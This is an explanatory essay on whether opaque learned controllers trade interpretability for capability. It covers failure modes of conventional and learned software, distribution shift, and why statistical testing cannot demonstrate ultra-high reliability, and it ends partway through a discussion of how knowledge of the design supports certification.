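# Interpretability, capability and overtrust in opaque AI controllers

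## The claim and the terms it needs

A controller is the part of a system that repeatedly reads the state of something, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a computer network, and chooses the next action. Engineers used to write the rules of nearly every controller by hand. They can now also train one by stating a goal, supplying data or a simulation, and letting an optimisation procedure find behaviour that scores well. A trained controller can perform better on average than the software it replaces but be much harder to understand. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether people should accept less understanding in return for better performance, and some deny that this trade-off exists.

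Suppose a chemical plant's controller follows a few hundred rules that the plant's engineers can read. A supplier offers to replace it with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers (its weights) that a training procedure has adjusted. The network made fewer errors in trials, but neither the plant's staff nor the supplier can tell how it arrives at a valve setting. The plant's safety engineer objects that the plant would be giving up understanding for performance, and that the network will one day fail in a way no one foresaw, after the staff have stopped watching it because of its good record.

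### Three questions in one objection

The engineer's objection runs together three questions that need separate evidence:

- The cost question: does choosing an interpretable system mean accepting lower capability?
- The failure question: do opaque learned systems fail in ways that are harder to foresee than the failures of conventional software?
- The trust question: does good average performance, combined with opacity, lead operators to overestimate reliability?

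Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. Suppose the plant's engineers improve their rules until the readable controller matches the network in trials. Choosing the readable controller then sacrifices no performance at this plant, although the network might still behave bizarrely when a sensor drifts. Or suppose the rules do perform worse, but the plant runs in such a narrow range of conditions that the trials covered nearly all of them. The network then has a real advantage, and there are few conditions left in which it could behave unexpectedly.

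Trust also varies independently. *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* (Nusser, 2009), a doctoral thesis from the University of Magdeburg, described specialists who were suspicious of learned systems because they could not interpret or validate them. Opacity made those specialists more cautious, the opposite of the overtrust that safety engineers fear. Operators can also overtrust a controller whose code they could read in full. Psychologists have long studied "automation complacency", the drop in attention that reliable automation can cause, in systems without machine learning.

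Separating the three questions matters because the answers affect what the operator should do. If readable rules control the plant as well as the network does, the operator can keep the rules, and the other two questions hardly matter. If the network performs better but fails in strange ways, and the staff know this, the operator can add alarms, limits and a manual override. Those measures lose much of their value if the staff believe they will never need them.

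### Capability, reliability and trust

Conventional software means programs whose rules people specify and can trace line by line to requirements. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, contrasted it with learned systems in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. A conventional programmer writes each instruction, while the developer of a learned system chooses a goal and the rough skeleton of a network, and a search procedure fills in the weights. To correct a mistake, developers of learned systems usually add examples of the hard case to the training data and train again instead of editing a line of code. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from data or reward in this way. Often there is no complete list of requirements to check it against. Fraunhofer IESE's *SAFE AI* points out that developers frequently cannot fully describe what such a system must do, because the situations it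 will meet are practically endless.

Capability is how well a system does its task on average, as measured by a benchmark or trial. Reliability is the probability that it works without a harmful failure over a stated period and in stated conditions. A system can improve in one and get worse in the other. For example, the plant's rules might make fifty errors in ten thousand decisions, each a slightly wasteful setting. The network might make ten, nine of them wasteful settings and one that overpressurises a vessel. The network would be more capable because it makes fewer errors, but less reliable because one of them is harmful.

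The conditions in the definition of reliability matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. This was correct in the hospital's data because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of it, and the link between asthma and lower risk would have disappeared.

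Overtrust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Overreliance is accepting a system's output, or no longer checking it, when one should not. The two usually occur together, but an operator with forty alarms to answer may accept a setting they doubt, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that overreliance. An operator with complete faith in the controller may still check every setting because plant rules require it, so a record of button presses would not detect the overtrust.

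Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's actual reliability case by case. Lipton argues that anyone who hands over control to a model should care about which cases it gets right as well as how many. A human supervisor adds little if the model errs only where people do too, but can always contribute if it errs on cases that people find easy, however high its average accuracy.

### Three senses of interpretability

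Interpretability is the degree to which a plant operator can see from a system's inner workings why it gives an output and what it will do on a new input. "Transparency" means the same thing here. A system is opaque, or a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot in practice follow its workings. Researchers have used these words loosely, and Lipton tried to define them more precisely by separating three properties.

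A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can use its input and parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions along every path has about a million end points, but a person can trace any single decision in twenty steps. This helps an investigator who wants to know why the controller opened a valve yesterday, but it is much less help to an engineer who must find out before installation whether any of the end points is dangerous.

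A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense to a person. For example, one branch of a decision tree might collect all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must also mean something to a person, which rules out many models built on heavily processed data. Even then, the explanation can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

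In Lipton's account, algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the term to models whose route from input to output can be analysed mathematically, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored ones. Neither kind of transparency is much help to a plant operator on its own. An operator who knows that training will converge still does not know what the finished controller will do when a pipe is blocked.

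Some surveys rank the three properties so that a model with one of them also has those below it. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This holds only if calling a model "simulatable" means more than that a person can do its calculations by hand. A person could work through a neural network of a dozen weights that way without knowing what any of the weights stood for.

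Large conventional programs are the opposite case, decomposable but not simulatable. No one can hold a few hundred thousand lines of control code in mind, but an engineer can open any line and find out which requirement it serves. The realistic comparison at the plant is therefore between software that people can understand piece by piece and a network they cannot yet usefully take apart. People can rarely understand the whole of either one fully. There is also no agreed scale for comparing their interpretability. When Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods, they used proxies such as the size of a tree and did not try to measure interpretability itself.

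### Readable by design or explained afterwards

A developer who wants people to understand a system can build a model that is readable from the start, or build an opaque one and add an explanation later, called a "post-hoc" explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) uses "interpretability" for an understanding of the internal mechanism and "explainability" for a comprehensible account of a decision, though many authors use the words interchangeably.

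With a readable model, the explanation is the mechanism itself. A post-hoc explanation is separate and only approximates the mechanism, so it can be wrong when the model is right, or plausible when the model is wrong. One technique colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different colouring. He also describes a technique directly relevant to controllers, in which researchers trained one model to choose actions in a game and a second to put the strategy into words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to sound like a person explaining a move, but nothing in the training ensured that its explanations matched how the first model chose its actions.

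Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that where the stakes are high, developers should give up on explaining black box models after the fact and design interpretable models from the outset. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working knowledge of a black box and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The two claims are partly compatible. An approximate explanation may well help a doctor in ordinary situations, when the model behaves as the explanation suggests, but a safety case depends on unusual situations, where the explanation is most likely to differ from the model's actual behavior.

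Language models complicate the distinction because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read that text without understanding the model's weights. A system's monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. A system can be quite monitorable and still be a black box in all three of Lipton's senses.

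### Airbags and the "common view"

Nusser's thesis grew out of a control problem in which mistakes can't be undone. A car's airbag controller must recognise a crash from its sensors and fire the right restraints. In *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*, Nusser, Otte and colleagues explain that in a front crash the controller must do this within 15 to 30 milliseconds and can fire only once. Crash data are scarce, so large regions of the space of possible sensor readings contain no examples. The chapter describes a support vector machine, a learned classifier that draws a boundary between categories, whose decision changed unexpectedly in a region without training data. An engineer can spot such a fault by plotting the boundary when there are two inputs, but can't draw that plot when there are many.

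Nusser's remedy was to replace one large model with an ensemble of submodels, each using only two or three inputs so that it could be drawn and specialists could inspect it separately. Combining the submodels makes up for the weakness of each one. The thesis presents the result as a guarantee of correctness, which is stronger than inspection alone can support, because the specialists must recognise a bad boundary and understand how the submodels combine. The work was nevertheless an early attempt to get good predictions without giving up readability, by people who had an actual device to certify.

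Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, relied heavily on the thesis in MIRI's 2013 essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He could not identify a consensus, so he summarised what he called a common view. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but a transparent system permits further checks, including formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Unfortunately, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. The essay supports this mainly with quotations from engineers and textbook authors, so it is good evidence of what specialists believed but weak evidence of how much transparency reduces capability. It also quotes a warning from the computer scientist John Fox that a verified design is only as sound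 as its author's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

Muehlhauser then raised difficulties for the view he had just summarised, one of which was scale. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but it is far from clear that a system with 100,000 rules is easier to understand than a network with 100,000 nodes. One can at least use the Bayesian network to find the probability of a particular statement. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that when there are enough rules, even simple ones, nobody can work out the decision in their head. If so, knowing which type of method a system uses tells us little about how transparent it is, a possibility that Muehlhauser raised separately.

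He also asked how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. MIRI's essay mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which a United States warship shot down in 1988, partly because of an unclear display on the ship's weapons system. Readable code would not have helped the crew in those minutes. The same holds at the plant, where the night-shift operators use different screens from the engineers who can read the rules.

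### Where the disagreement lies

*Software 2.0* treats the trade-off as real and worth making. It expects developers in many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't, and it predicts that learned programs will spread wherever people can test results easily and repeatedly. Rudin and her co-authors consider the trade-off mostly a myth. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), they find no evidence that interpretability generally reduces accuracy, though they concede that extremely small models almost always lose some. MIRI's essay treats the tension as real and dangerous, and argues that designers of safety-critical systems should put reliability ahead of capability.

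A fourth group would tolerate opacity where other assurance is strong, just as doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Blackman partly agrees in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finding the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not as a case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. A controller that moves valves without human approval is acting autonomously.

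## How conventional software fails and how learned controllers fail

Before a controller can move valves without human approval, engineers have to look for ways it could cause harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned components in systems that can injure people, describes the usual procedure in eight steps. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and choose safeguards. They turn the safeguards into requirements, build the system to meet them and check that it does. They monitor the system once it is running, and they document their work, including every later change, for whoever certifies the system.

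### From a hazard to a line of code

Suppose one hazard at the chemical plant is a bursting vessel. The engineers add a requirement that the controller relieve the pressure before it becomes dangerous. A specification then defines how the software will do this, for example by opening valve 12 within two seconds of any reading above 8 bar, and a programmer turns the specification into code.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking of such a chain into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirement, that the code meets the specification, and that any code that serves no requirement, such as the unused parts of a purchased library, can do no harm. To help with these tasks, they can use requirements tracing, which links each piece of code to the requirement it serves, static analysis, which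 examines code without running it, and model checking, which explores the states that a model of the system can reach. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part could fail and what would happen next.

Programs still have faults after all this. The vent code may work exactly as specified and still let the vessel burst, because a blocked pipe has cut the pressure sensor off from the vessel. This is a specification error, because the engineers assumed that the sensor would always read the vessel's pressure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, identifying such assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job.

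Logic errors are faults in the rules themselves. One rule may open valve 12 when the pressure is high while another closes it when the tank below is full, with no rule for which takes priority. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s and drew conclusions from large sets of rules, fell out of favour partly because individually reasonable rules could contradict each other or leave gaps.

Timing faults depend on the order of events. In a race condition, two processes use the same data and the result depends on which reaches the data first. In a post-mortem quoted by InfoQ (2025), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced an outage in October 2025 to a "latent race condition" in the software that automatically manages internet addresses for one of its databases. The race left an empty or incorrect address record for the database, according to Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post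 mortem*. Customers had trouble reaching the database for just under three hours, but the failure spread to other services, and attempts to launch new servers failed until after half past ten the next morning.

Software can also fail when every part works correctly. For example, the plant's fire-suppression system might cut the power to a burning area, including the power that valve 12 needs to open. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that proof that a component meets its specification does not show how it will interact with other components.

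These software faults are systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in the design rather than from wear. A pump, by contrast, wears out, and engineers can measure how long pumps last on average. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that counting systematic failures as if they were random does little to uncover the mistakes behind them. Someone has to find those mistakes, which is much easier if the design is readable.

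### Training data as an incomplete specification

With a learned controller, engineers can still require that the vessel not burst, but they cannot work out from this what any particular weight should be. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, contrasts this with conventional design, in which engineers derive each level of requirements from the level above and can explain the connection. It concludes that in a learned system "those links are broken", because a network may consist of thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a higher requirement.

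A set of training examples replaces the missing specification. The National Academies committee points out that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the controller's output changes smoothly. If the training data pair 6 bar with a valve one quarter open and 8 bar with a valve half open, the engineers hope that 7 bar will produce something in between. They can check this for one sensor, but for camera images it is hard even to define "in between", because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels.

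Distribution shift follows from this incompleteness, and the committee distinguishes three causes. The first is training data that cover only some of the conditions the system was designed for. A network trained on clear photographs of stop signs has difficulty with signs in harsh conditions, and a robot grasps objects much less successfully when the shape of its gripper changes. The second is training data from a simulator that differs from reality. Developers often use simulators because real examples of dangerous events are scarce. The third is a change in how often each kind of case occurs, as when developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that mostly treats military veterans.

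That third kind of shift does damage because training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, which can mean more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. This is a problem for a safety system because ten years of plant logs consist almost entirely of normal operation, and a network can do very well on them while handling the few emergencies badly. Engineers can counter this by listing scenarios in advance and setting a stricter accuracy target for the dangerous ones, as the committee recommends. But they can only do so for scenarios they have thought of, and people who write specifications for conventional software have the same limit.

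### Wrong cues, altered inputs and undetected novelty

A learned system can also give right answers for the wrong reason. The National Academies report describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as important evidence for a bear. Such a system can pass its tests if the test and training photographs come from the same source, but it will fail on a bear in a summer forest or a husky in snow. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk had a similar fault. A conventional programmer could make this mistake only by writing a rule about snow, which a reviewer would probably question. To find such a fault in a network, engineers can change the backgrounds of test images and see whether the answers change, or use explanation tools that show which parts of an image mattered.

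Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network err. In one demonstration, a faint pattern added to a picture of a school bus made AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, label it an ostrich. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each add up to a large change overall, and an attacker can choose changes that move the image across the network's boundary between buses and ostriches. Stickers on real traffic signs can also cause misclassification. Redundancy offers less protection than one would expect, because an altered input that fools one network often fools others trained on different data, as the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes.

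Outputs can also flip without an attacker. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. In the sequence of classifications that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the car's radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its laser scanner, or lidar, then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, settled on "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, changed to "unknown" at 1.5 and returned to "bicycle" at 1.2. Because of these changes, the tracking software never established where she was heading. The priority scheme that combined the car's sensors added to the problem with the learned classifiers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a particularly poor method, and a steadier one might have made better use of the same changing labels.

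One remedy is a novelty detector, which compares each new input with the system's training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The committee calls networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If the pressure of the plant's steam supply stayed constant throughout training, the network may have learned to ignore it. A detector that relies on the network's internal representation would then miss a sudden change in steam pressure.

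Novelty detectors are difficult to test. Once engineers have collected examples of a new situation, they usually want to train on them, and then the situation is no longer new. They can hold some examples back for testing, but nobody can check before the system goes into use whether these resemble future surprises. Detectors that check whether a system is within its intended operating conditions have a similar weakness. A car that may drive itself only in clear weather has to recognise fog, and if it uses a learned vision system to do so, that system will sometimes be wrong.

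Most of these examples come from computer vision, where inputs have thousands of dimensions. A valve controller with six sensors is an easier case, because engineers can cover much more of its range with data and tests. But each action a controller takes changes the next set of readings, so a small error can push the plant towards conditions that the training data did not include. The committee warns that controllers trained by trial and error can be highly effective on complex systems and still become unstable.

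### Determinism is not the dividing line

In many descriptions of AI, the difference is instead that a program always gives the same output for the same input and a neural network does not. The web page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group on standards for AI in aviation, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of such systems. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) likewise argues that neural networks violate the assumption that identical inputs produce identical outputs.

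A network whose weights no longer change is usually deterministic. It multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so if it receives the same readings tomorrow, it will choose the same valve setting. The FAA classes systems of this type as "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and distinguishes them from systems that go on learning in service, although the same document later mentions "the stochastic nature of AI". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* itself quotes a more accurate description from a European aviation study, that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". This describes how the network came to behave as it does and does not imply that its output varies at random when it runs.

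Language models are a partial exception. Their operators usually have them pick each word at random from a weighted list, so answers to the same question differ. Answers can vary even with this randomness switched off, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of the sums matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the order of its sums depends on how many arrive at once, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

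These differences are small. In *Exact Sparse Assignment with Costly Target Embeddings* (2026), processing the same text alongside different texts changed the numbers in a model's output by at most about a thousandth. That is enough to change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and one changed word can alter everything after it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical runs.

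Engineers can remove most of this variation. *DiFR* (2025) describes how suitable low-level routines give identical results as long as the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adds that a few routines vary even between identical runs, and that replacing them solves the problem. The variation comes from how companies run their servers and has little to do with learning. Conventional software can be less repeatable. A race condition may appear once in a million runs and vanish when an engineer tries to observe it, whereas a frozen network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same readings.

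### Tracing a failure and repairing it

Readable intent matters more once investigators have reproduced a failure. If the conventional controller fails to open the vent, they can replay the readings, find the comparison with 8 bar, trace it to its requirement and learn that the requirement's author trusted the sensor. They can then search the program for every other rule that relies on the same sensor, which may prevent other accidents.

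Investigators can replay the readings through the network and follow every multiplication, but the weights contain no record of what anyone intended. They may suspect that the training data had no examples of blocked pipes, or that the network relied on a misleading cue, and they can test these ideas by changing the inputs or retraining the network. Even if they find the cause of this failure, they have no list of the other places where the same fault might occur.

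Repairs differ in a similar way. A programmer can change one rule and rerun the old tests. Engineers also partition programs, separating the critical parts from the rest so that a change or fault in one part cannot easily affect another. These practices don't guarantee that a repair stays local, but they make its consequences easier to predict. By contrast, retraining a network on examples of blocked pipes adjusts weights that also determine its response to everything else, so the new version may fail in situations the old one handled correctly.

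For this reason the FAA would require a separate safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, and it acknowledges that this limits how often developers can release updates. The National Academies committee, however, wants engineers to keep improving systems in open environments by collecting new situations and retraining as they appear. These demands conflict, and until new versions can be checked quickly, operators will have to choose between a network with known faults and a repaired one that has not yet been checked.

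### Programs that nobody has read

The comparison so far has assumed that someone can read the conventional program, which is often doubtful. A large company's software may contain millions of lines written by people who left years ago. Investigators may also lack the records they need. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that logging should be treated as a critical function, citing how hard it was to prove that the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system had failed.

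AI has made the problem worse by writing code faster than people can read it. The National Academies' defence software report quotes a partner at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, as saying in March 2025 that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of its current companies. The report also describes "vibe coding", in which a person instructs a language model in ordinary language and never looks at the resulting program. The committee thought it irresponsible to rely on such a program, but said it might be useful for working out what the requirements should be. It also cited a study of an early coding assistant in which about 40% of the generated code had known types of security weakness. Coding tools have improved greatly since those studies, but the code they produce can still go unread.

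Although software of this kind is called conventional and its code is readable, there may be no requirements to trace it to and nobody who knows why it works as it does. If the supplier of the plant's "readable" controller produced it this way, the safety engineer has less reason to prefer that controller to the network.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

Much of the evidence above supports the view that learned systems just have software's familiar problems in a more severe form. Written specifications are incomplete too, as the blocked pipe shows. Conventional programs also respond abruptly to small changes. For example, a rule with a threshold at 8 bar treats 7.99 and 8.01 bar differently. Both kinds of system are normally deterministic, and both become unreadable if they are large enough. Some of the most notorious failures, including those of the Therac-25 radiation machine and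 the Boeing 737 MAX, involved no machine learning.

People who hold this view can add that exaggerating the difference does harm. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, many developers abandoned requirements engineering because they believed machine learning was an entirely new kind of software engineering. The defence software committee found that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to AI-enhanced software. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained systems that no longer change. Those regulations require equipment to perform its function and designers to limit the effects of failures.

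However, applying the same standards to a learned controller does not mean it can meet them. An engineer can find the threshold at 8 bar by reading the code and can test both sides of it, but a network's abrupt changes are not written down anywhere. The FAA concedes that in a failure mode analysis the abnormal behaviour of a learned system "may not be identified, or even identifiable". The National Academies report also contrasts an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, but the gap is so wide that designers have to treat errors by a vision system as part of normal operation. For example, a car that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down and look again.

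Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, finds that standard verification techniques mostly work for rule-based AI but not for machine learning, because they cannot handle software whose internal structure is closed to analysis. On this account, the important boundary is between systems that engineers can analyse and systems that they cannot, and a conventional program can fall into the second group. A company that cannot understand a conventional program can pay engineers to read it, document it and rewrite the worst parts. This may be ruinously expensive, but engineers know how to do it. No comparable procedure exists for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby's description of learned systems as "both an evolution and a step change" therefore seems right, because the failures are largely familiar but engineers lose much of their ability to find them in advance.

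Aviation specialists are trying to build a substitute for the missing chain. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, proposes that developers show that their data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and that the network handles unexpected inputs. It leaves open how much evidence would be enough. In early December 2026, the European standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, was still a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December.

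### What operators can carry over

People who have worked with conventional software for years expect an error message when something is wrong. The network does not produce one. It turns any set of numbers into a valve setting, which looks equally definite whether or not the readings resemble the training data. The plant's engineers can still add an ordinary check that displays a warning and rejects impossible readings before they reach the network. An alarm from a novelty detector is worth heeding, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the readings resemble the training data. Conventional programs can also fail without warning, but their programmers can at least add a message for each fault they foresee.

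Operators also expect a manual to list a system's limits. Engineers can still write a rule such as "do not use below minus 10 degrees" for a learned system if they know that its training data stop there. But some of its limits involve combinations of readings, or cues that nobody has noticed. The owners of the bear classifier could not have warned users about summer photographs until someone discovered that it relied on snow.

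Staff who know a bug well learn to work around it. They can still do this with a frozen network when the readings are exactly the same, but two blockages that look identical to an operator may produce slightly different readings and quite different responses from the network. Retraining may remove the old bug and introduce others. When a company rents a language model over the internet, the provider may even replace the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* warns. An operator who wants bugs to be repeatable should therefore insist on a fixed version and a complete log of its inputs.

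Experience with human colleagues is a poor guide too. The FAA advises against describing AI in human terms, partly because this creates the false impression that it will malfunction as a person would. A tired colleague often looks tired and makes more mistakes on hard tasks, whereas a network may handle a difficult start-up perfectly and then fail on a routine shutdown.

Safety engineers have long dealt with components they do not fully trust by limiting the damage those components can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that many safety systems switch to a reduced but safe mode when uncertainty becomes too great. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a simple conventional program that checks each action of the learned component and overrides it if necessary. For example, a guard can use ordinary navigation equipment to keep an experimental drone inside a permitted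 block of airspace. At the plant, the old rule that opens valve 12 above 8 bar could serve as a guard for the network. Operators would again have readable limits and clear error messages for the hazards the guard covers, provided that the guard itself does not depend on learned perception. The guard would still rely on the pressure sensor, so the engineers would have to deal with the blocked pipe separately.

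## What a good average record can and cannot prove

The network's supplier might answer the safety engineer by citing, say, several thousand hours of trials without a dangerous failure. That is real evidence, but the failures that matter most at the plant are rare, and a clean record proves little about rare failures unless it is extremely long.

### Three divided by n

Suppose the network has controlled all n emergencies it has faced. Suppose also that these were a fair sample of the emergencies the plant will face, that the outcome of one had no effect on the next, and that the network has the same unknown chance p of failing each time. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a run unlikely, so statisticians find the value of p at which the chance of the run falls to 5% and rule out anything higher "with 95% confidence".

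Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 emergencies without a failure, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than about 1% of emergencies, and after 3,000, in fewer than 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the supplier cannot show that from the record alone.

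"95% confidence" here means that a network worse than the bound would have produced such a clean record at most one time in twenty. The probability that the network is better than the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the network before the trials.

The rule also works for hours. Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side. The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a critical system that just met the target, would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and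 an aircraft has many critical systems.

### Tests that would take centuries

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) started from an even stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

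Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a one in eleven chance of surviving the next 10,000. To be 95% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have watched it run for 19,000 hours without failure.

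In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of driverless cars is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there are deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

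The result is much less discouraging for more common harms. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers. Developers can therefore learn a lot about everyday mistakes from a test fleet. But measuring the cars' safety takes longer as they become safer.

In December 2025 a contributor to a mailing list on system safety accused the RAND researchers of choosing their numbers to fit a conclusion. Strigini (2025) replied on the same list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He conceded that the assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a developer's evidence is insufficient even when every mile counts as relevant, it will hardly be sufficient when the software has changed several times.

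### Attempts to shorten the test

Some systems can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system, which acts only a few times in its life, comes closer to this than a flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second. Computers have become far cheaper since then, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then about the simulator and the procedure that decides whether each response was correct. The plant's supplier could simulate three million emergencies in a week and learn nothing about blocked pipes if the simulator assumes that every pipe is clear.

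Engineers have also tried to extrapolate by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs. For one, the curve reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken about 340,000 years. Common faults appear early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the clean record from before the repair no longer describes the program.

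Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program, then take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Voting can still help, but testing can't establish how much it helps at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure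 rate by a factor of more than 300.

A supplier's good reputation gives only limited assurance about its next project. If a development method has met its target on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance.

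### How knowledge of the design fills the gap

These calculations apply to any program that people judge only by its behaviour, so a few thousand hours of testing prove as little about hand-written flight software as about a neural network. Yet regulators approve flight software after roughly a thousand test flights, and it has a very good record. Airbus A320 series aircraft had made over 62 million flights when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) tried to explain why this practice works.

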